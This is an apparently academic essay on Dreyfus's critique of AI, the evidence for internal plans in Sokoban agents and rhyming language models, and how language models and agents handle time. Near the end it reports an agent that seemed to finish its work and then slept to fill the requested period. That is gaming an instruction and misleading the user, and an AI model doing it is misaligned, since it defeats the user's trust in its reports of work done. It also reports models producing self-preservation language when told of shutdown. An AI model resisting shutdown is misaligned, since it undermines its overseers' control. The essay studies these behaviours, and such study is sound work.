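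Wheeler suggests explaining movement between contexts by *continuous reciprocal causation*, in which many parts of a system keep changing how the others work, so that no part has a fixed function. His examples include GasNets, small artificial networks in which a simulated gas spreads from some units and changes how nearby units respond. He interprets Freeman's account of the brain in the same way. He also concedes that he had paid too little attention to the general familiarity with the world that, for Dreyfus, underlies every particular skill.

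The cricket is a good counterexample to the claim that a mechanism must look up what is relevant. But evolution determined what matters to a cricket, much as Agre and Chapman determined what matters to Pengi, so the example doesn't explain how anything comes to matter in the first place. GasNets were supposed to help explain this, but researchers had used them only for simple homing and discrimination tasks. Wheeler himself calls the evidence far from decisive.

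### An evolved agent meets an obstacle

Borrett and Kwan (2008), in *Understanding Understanding*, look for a physical counterpart of lived time in the changing activity of a network. They draw on a 2006 experiment in which Borrett and colleagues bred agents over many generations, selecting those that scored best on a two-step movement task. Once the agents did the task well, the researchers added an obstacle, something the agents had never met before. The vast majority failed, but several found a way around it.

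As the successful agents went round the obstacle, fast fluctuations made up a larger share of their network's activity. The collision alone doesn't explain this change, since it continued while the agents were moving past the obstacle. Borrett and Kwan identify the mixture of slow and fast fluctuations with *temporality*, the stretch of past and future that frames a person's experience. On their interpretation, this frame is indistinct while action goes smoothly and becomes more immediate and definite when something gets in the way.

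Borrett and Kwan also propose a way for an agent to monitor how well it is coping. In many systems, the strength of each component of a signal varies with its frequency, f, roughly as 1/f^α. If α is 0, all frequencies are equally strong and the signal is random. A larger α means more predictable behaviour, and Borrett and Kwan suggest that a value near 1 is the best balance between spontaneity and constraint. A network that received a running measure of α could detect when it was losing that balance, but they had not built such a network.

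The experiment improves on Pengi in one way, because the successful agents dealt with something that nobody had prepared them for. The comparison with lived time is much weaker. Borrett and Kwan mention that stock markets and earthquakes follow the same kind of law, and nobody thinks an earthquake anticipates its future. How fast a network's activity changes is different from what, if anything, the agent expects to happen. Borrett and Kwan accept that an outside observer could reasonably describe the change as a switch from automatic to reactive control.

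### Relevance without rules

To support his doubts about computers, Dreyfus quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who wrote in 1983 that nobody had any idea how a computation could bring a whole system of beliefs to bear on a single question. That is no longer true. Most current language models are *transformers*, networks that calculate how much weight to give the other words in a text when processing each word. Training sets the numbers used in these calculations. If a text says that a horse is allergic to goldenrod and that goldenrod grows all round the course, a current model can point out the problem even though nobody has written a rule about goldenrod.

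A defender of Dreyfus could reply that such a model gets its sense of relevance from people, whose bodies and concerns shaped the text it learned from. The test described in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) makes this reply harder to defend. It consists of unfamiliar, turn-based environments, similar to small video games, that come without instructions. The player has to find out what the moves do, what counts as success and how to achieve it, all of which Pengi's designers had worked out for it. The environments avoid language and specialist knowledge, and the score depends partly on how efficiently the player acts.

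At the launch in March, people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1 per cent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

These environments are still small, and their designers limited what could matter in them. But Dreyfus complained that the programmers of earlier "micro-worlds" had also decided beforehand what was relevant for the program, and in ARC-AGI-3 the model has to discover this for itself. The model's success undermines his claim that a machine would need a model of our bodies and motives to cope with changing relevance. It also makes Wheeler's suggestion look unnecessary for performance. He listed uniform units and orderly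 one-way passes among the features that restrict ordinary networks, and transformers have both, although they take each word they produce as further input.

The regress argument still holds, because these systems do not rely on a list of rules for when other rules apply. Dreyfus's argument about having a world also holds, but only if we separate relevance to a goal from mattering to an agent. Too much salt is relevant to making a good loaf, whoever or whatever is making it, but whether the loaf turns out well also matters to the baker. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can find what is relevant to a goal, so neither a perfect score nor a score near zero shows whether winning matters to the model.

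Dreyfus thought that performing well and having a world went together, because people notice what bears on their tasks when those tasks matter to them. This may well be true of people. But a Heideggerian now has to accept either that some artificial agents have a world or that performing well does not require one. The second seems better. Heidegger's description of human life, including what he called care, can stand without Dreyfus's prediction about machines.

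### Do errors reveal a missing world?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, resist this separation, arguing that the lack of a world still shows in performance through fluent falsehoods, or *hallucinations*. A transformer relates words only to other words. People's sense of time, mood, practical use and concern rules out some combinations in advance, such as Aristotle being Galileo's pupil. A model lacks these constraints and always has to produce another word. On this view, better data and added tools can hide the resulting errors but cannot remove their cause.

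As evidence, the paper gives seven replies from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, and matches each to a part of Heidegger's philosophy. When told that a flashlight was in the drawer and the batteries were on the shelf, the model put the flashlight on the shelf. It also had a man without an umbrella reach for sunscreen because the forecast was for heavy rain. Other examples are less convincing. In one, a woman alone in a dark room wonders whether she has paid the gas bill. The paper treats this as a failure of mood, but people do wonder about such things.

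If a model never has a world, this lack cannot explain why it answers one question correctly and another wrongly. Ackermann and Emanuilov note that a model that goes along with the story about Aristotle and Galileo may give the right dates when asked for them directly. The two prompts are worded differently, so the explanation must include how wording affects the network. They reply that ordinary causes explain when errors occur, while the missing world explains why errors persist. But people have a world and still say false things. Someone who did not know the dates might easily believe that Galileo taught Aristotle.

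Having to produce another word doesn't force a model to state something false, because it can output "I don't know". The paper says that training penalises refusals, which presupposes that models can refuse.

Ackermann and Emanuilov make a testable prediction that errors will cluster where a prompt calls for something like temporality or mood. But they do not compare error rates on such prompts with rates on others, and one of their categories covers any invented fact. They also attribute much of the models' apparent progress to tools and prompting strategies. Astra's higher score on the adapted setup fits that view, but the rise from under 1 per cent to 70.3 per cent on the standard setup is harder to explain this way.

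In their largest experiment, Ackermann and Emanuilov told twelve models that they were about to be shut down, with ten trials of each version of the prompt. Ten of the models used more self-preservation language when a fictional history of reasoning came before the announcement. A reminder that they had no self or goals reduced it in most of the models. Ackermann and Emanuilov conclude that the models were recombining what people have written about survival, which is plausible. But the experiment measures how prompts change what a model writes. Someone who discounts pleading after a fictional history as evidence of whether a model cares about surviving should also discount its silence after the reminder.

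## Plans found inside a Sokoban player and a rhyming language model

Pengi's two-kick trick looked planned although the program contained no plan, so behaviour alone is poor evidence of what an agent is aiming at. A language model's own words are not much better evidence. Researchers have therefore looked for plans inside trained networks, mostly in two steps. They first train a *probe*, a small program that reads a fact, such as where a box will go next, from a network's internal activity. Then they make an *intervention*, changing that activity to see whether the behaviour changes to match. The second step matters more because a probe can pick up information that the network never uses.

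### A network that works out its pushes

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The player moves around walls on an eight-by-eight grid and has to push four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and a single careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

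The Sokoban agent is *model-free*, which means that its designers gave it neither an explicit model of the game nor a procedure for searching through one, as some game-playing programs have. Training adjusted its connections over 250 million moves, using the rewards it received. The network has three recurrent layers, which all run three times before each move. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square, so its activity has the same layout as the board. Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced this design in 2019 and found that it solved more puzzles when it had extra time before its first move.

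Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. They guessed that this agent would store its plan square by square. One probe therefore predicts whether the agent will step onto a given square again, and from which direction. Another predicts whether it will push a box off that square, and which way. Each probe outputs up, down, left, right or never. The correct answers depend on the agent's later moves, so researchers can check them only after the game ends.

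The probes are deliberately simple. For each answer k, a probe multiplies the 32 numbers at a square, g, by 32 learned weights, w, and adds up the results:

lₖ = wₖ · g

The probe then picks the answer with the highest score. With only 160 weights for five answers, it can do little to compute a route itself. Probes that received the board instead of the network's activity did far worse, which suggests that the network had already computed the route.

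Together, the answers for all the squares usually form connected paths from boxes to targets. In Bush and colleagues' examples, several paths grow at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Sometimes a short route appears first, but it is blocked and a longer one replaces it. The researchers also made the agent stand still for its first five moves, which gave it fifteen extra rounds of computation. Over those rounds, the probes predicted its later behaviour more and more accurately, so the plan was improving before the agent moved. During training, the agent began to benefit from such pauses at about the time the probes began to work.

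For the interventions, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the network's activity along the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. When the routes were for the agent itself, it took the long one in 90 to 99 per cent of trials, depending on the layer they edited. When the routes were for a box, the agent pushed it along the long one in 56 to 81 per cent of trials. Random changes of similar size worked in at most about a third of trials.

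This is strong evidence that the agent uses the information the probes read, but weaker evidence that it sticks to a plan once it has one. Bush and colleagues stopped giving the new direction after the agent had followed it, but they repeated the edit to the short route at every move, so they kept steering the agent away from that route.

### A plan that the network has to keep

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined a similar Sokoban network and were able to read its plan without a probe. The network's layers have 96 channels altogether, each a grid of numbers covering the board, and 59 of these hold parts of future paths. For example, a high number at a square in a "right" channel means the agent will push a box right when one is on that square.

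The connections between these *path channels* extend a path one square at a time. When a path reaches a wall, a negative value spreads back along it and erases its last few steps, which lets another route take over. Competing routes also inhibit one another until the strongest wins. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, separate long-term channels store the second push until the first is over. Taufeeque and colleagues used their understanding of this mechanism to adjust the agent, which had trained only on ten-by-ten boards. When they multiplied the strength of the path-extending connections by 1.4, it solved a forty-by-forty level.

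In their most useful experiment for the question of commitment, they removed at each step what the path channels had carried over from earlier steps, and let the network fill them in again from the board. The solve rate dropped by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent, and to 37 randomly chosen path channels by 41.3 per cent.

Pengi and the door agent decided afresh at every step. The Sokoban agent also sees the whole board each time, but it does much worse if it has to restart its plan. This is probably because thinking takes time, which is also a reason Bratman gave for why humans plan. A few rounds of computation per move are not enough to solve a hard puzzle from scratch, so the network has to keep what it has already worked out.

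### Two meanings of "horizon"

How far ahead such an agent learns to look depends partly on how its training values the future. In reinforcement learning, a program usually learns to maximise a sum in which later rewards, r, count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer normally sets. If γ is 0.99, the weights on successive rewards (1, 0.99, 0.99² and so on) add up to 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100, and engineers say that the agent has an effective horizon of 100 steps. Rewards beyond that horizon still count, but less. A reward 100 steps away has a weight of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and one 500 steps away has a weight of about 0.007. If γ is 0.9, the effective horizon is 10 steps, and a reward 100 steps away counts for almost nothing.

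The length of a time step matters as much as the discount γ. Suppose the baker decides on her loaf at eight on Thursday evening and wants it by noon on Saturday, 40 hours later. An agent with a discount of 0.99 per hour would value the loaf on Thursday at 67 per cent of its full worth. If the designer used one-minute steps and kept the discount at 0.99 per step, the loaf would be 2,400 steps away and valued at about three parts in a hundred billion of its full worth. The baker's intention has no such discount. She may care less about distant things than near ones, but once she has decided on the loaf, she doesn't intend it any less because it is two days away.

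Husserl's horizon, which is not a distance, includes possibilities that nobody values or pursues, such as looking at the underside of a table. A discount factor sets how much a later reward is worth but does not determine what could happen. Changing it might lead training to produce an agent with different preferences, but would not by itself add or remove possibilities.

The path channels are a better candidate for something like Husserl's horizon. A number in one of them concerns a push the agent would make if a box were on that square, and Husserl likewise tied the unseen parts of a thing to what the perceiver could do. But the network suppresses the routes it doesn't choose, whereas a person who walks round a table to the left is still aware that she could have gone right.

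### Must a capable agent contain a model?

The connections that extend a path in the Sokoban network also encode where each push moves a box, so the network learned part of a model of the game without being explicitly trained to. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that something like this is unavoidable for a broad class of agents. Their result is relevant to Rodney Brooks's view that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour doesn't need an internal one.

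The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and that the agent can fully observe the environment's state. It also assumes that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, and doesn't change over time. Finally, the agent must be able to get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions.

The agent takes a goal as an input. A goal may be a chain of up to n subgoals in order, or a choice between such chains. A maintenance robot, for example, might have to repair a machine step by step or else find an engineer and report the fault. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. If all this holds and n is greater than 1, the agent's choices determine an estimate, P̂, of the true probability, P,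 that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error of this estimate has a limit:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose P is 0.5 and the agent's failure rate is 0.1. If the agent can handle chains of 51 subgoals, the estimate is within about 0.11 of the true value, and if it can handle chains of 501, the estimate is within about 0.03. An agent that reliably reaches more distant goals must therefore contain a more accurate model.

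The proof relies on giving the agent either-or goals and observing which alternative it pursues. Imagine a stiff door that opens on 70 per cent of pushes. With its first action, the agent must bet either that the door will open on at most k of the next 100 pushes or that it will open on more than k. A competent agent will switch alternatives when k is near 70, so the point at which it switches reveals the probability. Richens and colleagues also prove that no such method works on an agent that only has to produce the right result with its next action, because such an agent can do its task perfectly while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities.

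Real agents may fail completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main assumption. Richens and colleagues tested such agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The recovered model was still fairly accurate on average, and it improved as the agents mastered longer chains.

Richens and colleagues say the theorem shows only that a model is encoded in the agent's choices, not that the agent consults the model or plans with it. An outside algorithm extracts the model, much as Lloyd's second network read the first. A follower of Brooks could therefore accept the theorem and still deny that the agent contains a map, but would have to grant that an agent with varied goals needs to have learned how its actions turn out. The theorem also doesn't strictly cover either of the networks discussed here, because the Sokoban agent has one kind of goal and can't take another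 as input, and a language model rarely has a complete view of its environment. The evidence for these two networks therefore has to come from interventions.

### A rhyme word before the line

In 2025 Anthropic published a study of how its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Since a language model produces text a word or part of a word at a time, it could have chosen a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. It could also have chosen "rabbit" before starting the line.

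To find out, Anthropic's researchers trained a second network, called a *cross-layer transcoder*, to reproduce much of the model's internal computation in a more readable form. It has 30 million *features*. Only a few are active at any moment, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as a particular word or sound. The researchers traced which features had led to "rabbit". Because this trace describes the second network, they checked it by editing the original model's activity.

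The trace led back to the line break after "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active there, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like", which sets up a comparison with an animal. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which changed the construction of the line as well as its last word. They injected features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. In the carrot couplet, steering the model towards "green" worked only at the line break.

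This is better evidence than a probe could give, but it comes from a company's study of its own model, which outsiders cannot inspect. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence as resting on a few persuasive examples. The company's researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their method missed the planned words in the other poems or the model does not always plan its rhymes.

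### Which other models do this?

Several groups looked for the same thing in open models during 2026, and their results differ partly because they use "planning" differently. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a demanding standard that requires both forward and backward planning. In forward planning, the model represents a later word in a way that causes it to produce that word. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to write a lead-up that suits the word. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". Even if it represents Austin before writing "is", this would not be backward planning, because "is" would come next whatever the city.

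A simple example that qualifies is "Someone who handles financial records is", which the model should continue with "an" because the next word is "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with different numbers of parameters, the values set by training. Only the model with 14 billion parameters handled "an" consistently. When they switched off its features for the coming word, it produced "an" less often. When they amplified such features in smaller models that had got the article wrong, those models improved.

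Couplets gave a weaker result. When Hanna and Ameisen edited features at the end of the first line to change the rhyme, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did. In the larger Qwen models, features that respond to an approaching line ending become active partway through the second line, and the model then retrieves the rhyme sound from the first line.

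Maar and colleagues were more willing to credit language models with planning. They tested 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters and concluded that implicit planning is universal, and that even the smallest of these models do it. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they averaged its activity on first lines with each rhyme and added the difference between the two averages. One model had completed a couplet with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They then removed the first line and the last word of such couplets and asked the model to supply the missing word. When the second line had been written without steering, every model supplied a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, even though nothing now showed that the line came from a rhyming couplet.

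The two findings conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. A result above chance requires only that the line favour its rhyme somewhat. Hanna and Ameisen were still steering the model towards the new rhyme when it produced the last word, which may have hidden a small contribution from the rest of the line. A more serious problem is that steering worked in all of Maar and colleagues' models at the last word of the first line, which sets the rhyme, but had a pronounced effect at the line break only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, two of Google's open models. In the others, the edit may have changed the model's representation of the word it had to rhyme with, rather than a plan it had already made.

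Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, separate these possibilities by using both probes and an intervention on the same models. Their probes detected the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest models of three families. They then ran each model on a poem with a different rhyme and copied its activity at the line break into the original run, a technique called *activation patching*. In Gemma 3 27B, this produced the other poem's rhyme in up to 63 per cent of lines. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which drew on the rhyme word itself throughout the line. In those two models, the probes had found information that the model does not use. Size alone does not explain the difference, since the Llama model is the largest of the three.

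The most thorough negative result comes from Jacopin (2026), *Planning or Improvisation?*, which tested four smaller open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Injecting a word's feature at the line break had a strong but brief effect. In one model, the word became the *first* word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, but it did not change the rhyme at the end. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", begins with the injected word and still ends on the poem's own rhyme.

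Jacopin might have chosen the wrong features, so he also replaced the model's entire internal state at the line break with the state from a poem that differed only in the word that set the rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the change. He rightly treats this as a limit on where the Anthropic result applies rather than a refutation, since Claude 3.5 Haiku is a much larger model.

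A newer Claude model behaves more like the original one. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues returned to the carrot couplet with Claude Opus 4.6 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). They trained one copy of the model to describe its internal activity in words, and another to turn the description back into activity. The description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", converted the original and edited descriptions back into activity, and added the difference to the model's activity at that point. The edit succeeded about half the time, and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house".

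Some of the new lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as a sign that the edit did not give the model a fully coherent alternative plan. The real plan may be spread over several words or matter more in another layer. Their descriptions can contain false details, so the edit is better evidence than the description. But the edit involves only one couplet, so it can't show how often the model plans its rhymes.

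### Keeping a plan and reading it again

In Jacopin's line about the beach, something diverts the model at the start, but it still reaches its rhyme. This doesn't require determination, because the model can still read the first line. It can end on the right sound without having held on to anything, as a forgetful cook can finish a dish by checking the recipe before each step.

The same explanation applies to some of the evidence from probes. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) describes a random generation task in which the internal activity of two models predicted their next few outputs much better than later ones. The predictions became much better as a model's own output accumulated. The model may have been settling on a plan, or the text so far may have left fewer and fewer possible continuations.

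When Taufeeque and colleagues left the board in full view and removed only what the network had stored, the Sokoban agent failed at many puzzles, so it was not relying only on rereading the board. Ma and Rui found something similar in Gemma 3 27B, where information at the line break controls the rhyme even though the rhyme word itself is still in the text. These two systems have plans in a stronger sense than systems that reread their input.

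### From plan to commitment

Tani and Nolfi's network predicted its next sensor readings but had no effect on them. An internal plan does much more, because it concerns results several steps away and guides the steps that lead to them. The closest idea in phenomenology is Schutz's project, the act imagined in advance as already completed. When "rabbit" is active at the line break, the end of the line is in a sense present before the model writes the beginning, and the model writes towards it.

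The resemblance is limited because, as Hanna and Ameisen observe, the features they found seem simply to represent a word, whether or not the model is planning to use it. So the feature for "rabbit" does not itself present the rabbit line as something that will have been written, whereas Schutz thought the future perfect tense was part of what a person imagines. This omission would matter less to Bratman, who explains commitment by what an intention does rather than by how it presents its object.

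On Bratman's account, though, a successful intervention is not enough to show that a system has a commitment. A thermostat's setting also represents a result and helps bring it about, and nobody would call it a commitment. The baker's intention also ruled out the trip to the coast and persisted after the baker saw a cheap loaf.

At the line break, Claude 3.5 Haiku had not ruled out its alternatives in this way. "Rabbit" and "habit" were both active there, though the line could end on only one of them. This resembles the case of Bratman's video-game player, who tries for two targets without intending to hit both. The experiment did not show that the model had decided on "rabbit" before writing the line.

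The Sokoban agent has a better claim. Its competing routes suppress one another until one wins, which is something like ruling out options that conflict with a plan. When a route turns out to be blocked, the network searches for another way to get the box to a target, and it carries the result forward from move to move. It can also change which box goes to which target. Bush and colleagues show the agent adapting when walls appear or vanish, which is evidence of flexibility, but there is no test of whether it keeps to a plan when it has a mild reason not to. Someone could test this by opening a slightly shorter route when the agent is halfway along the old one and seeing whether it switches to save a move or two.

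Even if the agent passed, it would be committed only to the means of reaching its goal. Training fixed the goal itself, getting boxes onto targets, and the agent can't adopt, postpone or abandon it. A puzzle contains pauses and detours, but the agent never has to keep a plan while doing something else, as the baker does at work on Friday.

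## A conversation that can be paused: time in language models

The boxes in a Sokoban puzzle stay where they are however long the player takes to move. A chat with a language model can be paused in the same way. Suppose someone asks a model for a bread recipe, and the computer stops just after the model has written "Leave the dough to". A week later the computer starts again, the model writes "rise", and the recipe comes out the same as it would have without the delay.

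The delay makes no difference because the model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, with a separate computation for each. The computation takes in the text so far and gives every possible next token a probability. The length of the delay does not appear in the text, so it can't affect the result. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, Murray Shanahan (2025) observes that such a system can also be interrupted on other scales. A user may leave a month between two messages, and an operator could in principle halt the machine partway through computing a single token.

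An animal's brain has to keep up with the world. One of Shanahan's examples is a cook boiling a pan. In practice, nobody can pause the cook's brain, and if someone did, the pan would boil over.

### James's glow-worm and saddle

If a language model had experiences, they might be as separate as its computations. The American psychologist William James imagined a consciousness like this in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). He compared it to a glow-worm's spark, which lights the point it covers and leaves everything else dark. James thought it conceivable that a creature with such a consciousness could make sensible speeches while aware only of the word it was saying, but he doubted that it could manage much of a practical life.

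James meant the glow-worm as a contrast with human experience. He wrote that the present people live in is a "saddle-back", not a knife-edge, with some breadth from which they look both ways in time. In one experiment, listeners could take in forty strokes of sound as a whole if they grouped them. The strokes were 0.3 seconds apart and lasted twelve seconds in all, and James took about a dozen seconds as the limit of the present's breadth. Husserl's retention, primal impression and protention describe this present more exactly.

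Shanahan argues that a language model's design doesn't require the glow-worm picture. Each computation takes in the whole context window, so the earlier conversation affects the next token. The computation is also a prediction, so it concerns what comes next. (In the rhyme study, researchers also found that a word can be active inside a model well before the model writes it.) If people ever came to speak of such a system's experience of the present, its design wouldn't confine that experience to a single token.

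This rebuts a bad argument that a model's experience would be confined to the present instant, like James's glow-worm, but it doesn't show that the experience would span a stretch of time, like his saddle. The context window is a stored text, all of it equally present to the computation, so Husserl's objection to Brentano's "past" label applies to it too. Inferring separate experiences from separate computations is no better, because it mistakes a feature of the mechanism for a feature of the experience. Grush made the same criticism of the neural-network accounts of retention.

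Shanahan also uses James's image of experience as a string of beads. A person's surroundings usually change little from one moment to the next, so her beads would resemble a line of pearls. A model receives a series of tokens, each unlike the one before, so its beads would have assorted colours. Since people notice change against a stable background, he suggests that the model's consciousness would not include change as people know it.

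How different the beads look depends on what counts as a bead. If a bead is everything that one computation takes in, neighbouring beads are almost identical. To produce the 1,001st token of a conversation, a model takes in the 1,000 tokens before it, and it took in 999 of those to produce the 1,000th. James described human thought in much the same way, with a thought of A B C D E F G giving way to one of B C D E F G H.

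### Whether there is an answer to find

Shanahan has a more radical reason for resisting the choice between glow-worm and saddle. He questions the assumption that one of the two pictures is true of the model and that further research could establish which. He draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy, which examines how people use a word in practice instead of looking for a hidden thing that it names. People learned to use the word "conscious" among other embodied beings in a shared world. They might one day extend it to language models and still find no use for talk of how time passes for a model, in which case there would be nothing further to discover. Shanahan offers the coloured beads as a poetic image, not as a hypothesis about what a model's experience is like.

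The neuroscientist Anil Seth takes interruptibility much more seriously. In Noema's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, he points out that only the sequence of steps matters to a computation, so the gap between two steps could be a microsecond or a million years. A living thing has to resist decay all the time, which ties its brain activity to continuous physical time. Seth thinks consciousness probably depends on being alive, though he says he has no conclusive argument for this. *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time* (2026) argues that the parts of a conscious moment must come together in objective time. Without this requirement, current hardware is already enough for machine consciousness, but far fewer systems qualify if the paper is right.

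Interruptibility on its own seems weak evidence for either side. If someone could freeze a baker in the middle of kneading and restart her a week later with every particle in place, she would be puzzled by the date, but the freeze would not show that she had felt nothing before it. Seth's case therefore rests on his view of life, and the pause only illustrates it. Shanahan gives a good reason to doubt that the design of a language model could decide between James's two images, but he has not shown that there is nothing to decide. Someone who thinks that a creature either feels something or doesn't, whatever anyone says about it, will not accept that usage settles the matter.

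### What tools change

Shanahan limits his account to chat systems like those available in early 2024 and leaves out reasoning, tools and memory across conversations, all of which current agents have.

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. An operator can still pause it between any two tokens, but the amount the model writes now greatly affects how long the user waits. Memory adds material from earlier conversations to the context window, which gives the model more text about the past without changing how it relates to that text.

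Pausing a model makes the biggest difference when it uses tools. Suppose an agent finds a seat on a Saturday train, and someone pauses it for a week before it pays. The computation resumes where it stopped, and the next token is the same as it would have been without the pause. But the train has left, so the booking site returns an error, which enters the context window and changes everything the model writes afterwards. The agent is now in the same position as the cook with the pan, because its circumstances changed during the pause.

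Such an agent has to deal with *clock time*, the number of seconds or days that have passed. This is easy to confuse with *order in a text*, which words come before which, and with *lived duration*, how long something feels. A model has order in a text whenever it has the text, but only a system with experiences could have lived duration.

Order does not convert into clock time. *Large Language Models Live in Time*, a forum post, discusses units in which a model might measure time, including tokens, steps in a simulated environment and passes through the network. It takes these units from a report by the researcher Joe Carlsmith. None of them corresponds to a fixed amount of calendar time, because training can stop for a while and users reply when they like.

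### Estimating how long something takes

Could a model work out clock time from the length of a text? Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, propose that it could, by a simple conversion:

T_wall = T_tok × V

T_tok is the number of tokens, and V is the number of seconds each one takes. At 0.01 seconds per token, 500 tokens take five seconds. V is fairly steady for text the model writes, but not for text it receives, since a user may spend an hour on a short question or paste in a long article instantly.

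Wang and colleagues showed six open models 300 pairs of replies, told them that the same model had written both replies at a constant speed, and asked which had taken longer to generate. The models chose correctly between 67 and 92 per cent of the time. In a harder version, the prompt gave both token counts, along with timestamps showing that the longer reply had taken less time. The two smallest models chose correctly 13 and 16 per cent of the time, because they judged by length. Two models with 70 billion parameters or more scored 40 and 49 per cent, and two reasoning models scored 94 and 99 per cent.

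A model can do this using the fact that long texts take longer to write. Anyone could use the same fact to compare two finished transcripts, so the test doesn't show that a model registers time passing while it writes. The other two experiments have a similar limit. When a user claimed to be in a hurry, the models' answers became shorter, by about 11 per cent on the easiest set of questions and 5.5 per cent on the hardest, with little or no loss of accuracy. But people who ask for a quick answer usually want a brief one. In a game called BombRush, the model had to reach a hidden bomb on a grid before it went off, and each token it wrote used up some of the time left. Two of the four models tested wrote less as the time ran down. But the prompt stated the seconds remaining at every step, so the models only had to respond to a number.

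Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models to estimate how long each of 68 tasks would take them, such as writing a short program or a summary. The models then did the tasks, most of which took seconds. GPT-5's median estimate was about six times too high and GPT-4o's nearly four times. Two small open models tended to guess too low, and their guesses were not reliably related to the actual times. The models did no better when asked afterwards how long the tasks had taken. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8, and it reported 30 seconds for one ten-minute job with tools.

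Garikaparthi also gave the models pairs of tasks in which the one that looked harder was quicker. GPT-5 picked the slower task in only 2 of 11 pairs, which Garikaparthi takes as evidence that it was judging by apparent difficulty. That may be right, but the evidence is thin. The other three models scored close to half, and if all four had been guessing, at least one would have done this badly about one time in eight. In some pairs, the two tasks also took almost the same time, such as 9.4 and 10.1 seconds.

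### Agents with a clock

Newer agents can look up the time. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested three of them on 222 tasks, ranging from exam questions to research projects. They asked the agents to forecast how long a task would take and, in separate runs, to work on it for a set period, from about a minute to 60 hours. On 23 of the tasks, they also asked how long a finished run had taken. The "typical miss" below is the factor by which an agent was off, so 2 means twice or half the correct figure.

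| Agent | Runs that ended within 5% of the requested time | Typical miss on a requested time | Typical miss in forecasts | Typical miss looking back, without time cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.8 | 3.8 | 5.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.2 | 2.9 | 2.6 |

When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko made a request 16 times longer, Astra worked about 12 times longer, Sol five times and Fable less than twice. Fable mostly stopped when it had finished the task. The agents ran in Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, but swapping these programs between Fable and Astra made much less difference than the choice of model.

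The last column of the table shows where the agents get their sense of elapsed time. An agent's transcript normally contains timestamps and records of how long each tool took, and Sol relied on these to estimate how long its finished runs had taken. Its estimates were off by only about 7 per cent with this information, and typically by a factor of 5.4 after the researchers removed it.

Another example is Fable's handling of two hard exam questions, where it was asked to work for 75 seconds. In one of the runs, it reasoned for ten minutes before first checking the clock, then paced itself as if the period had just started, and answered after fifteen minutes. Its reasoning had given it no sign that its time was up. A person absorbed in a problem can also lose track of ten minutes, but she would seldom be surprised to learn that more than a minute had passed.

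Punctuality can also be a misleading sign that an agent has followed instructions. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko examined 158 of Astra's runs and found 14 in which it appeared to finish and then issued a command to sleep, pausing itself until the time was up. Its timing was excellent, but the user had asked it to work on the task for the whole period.

### Knowing the time and using it

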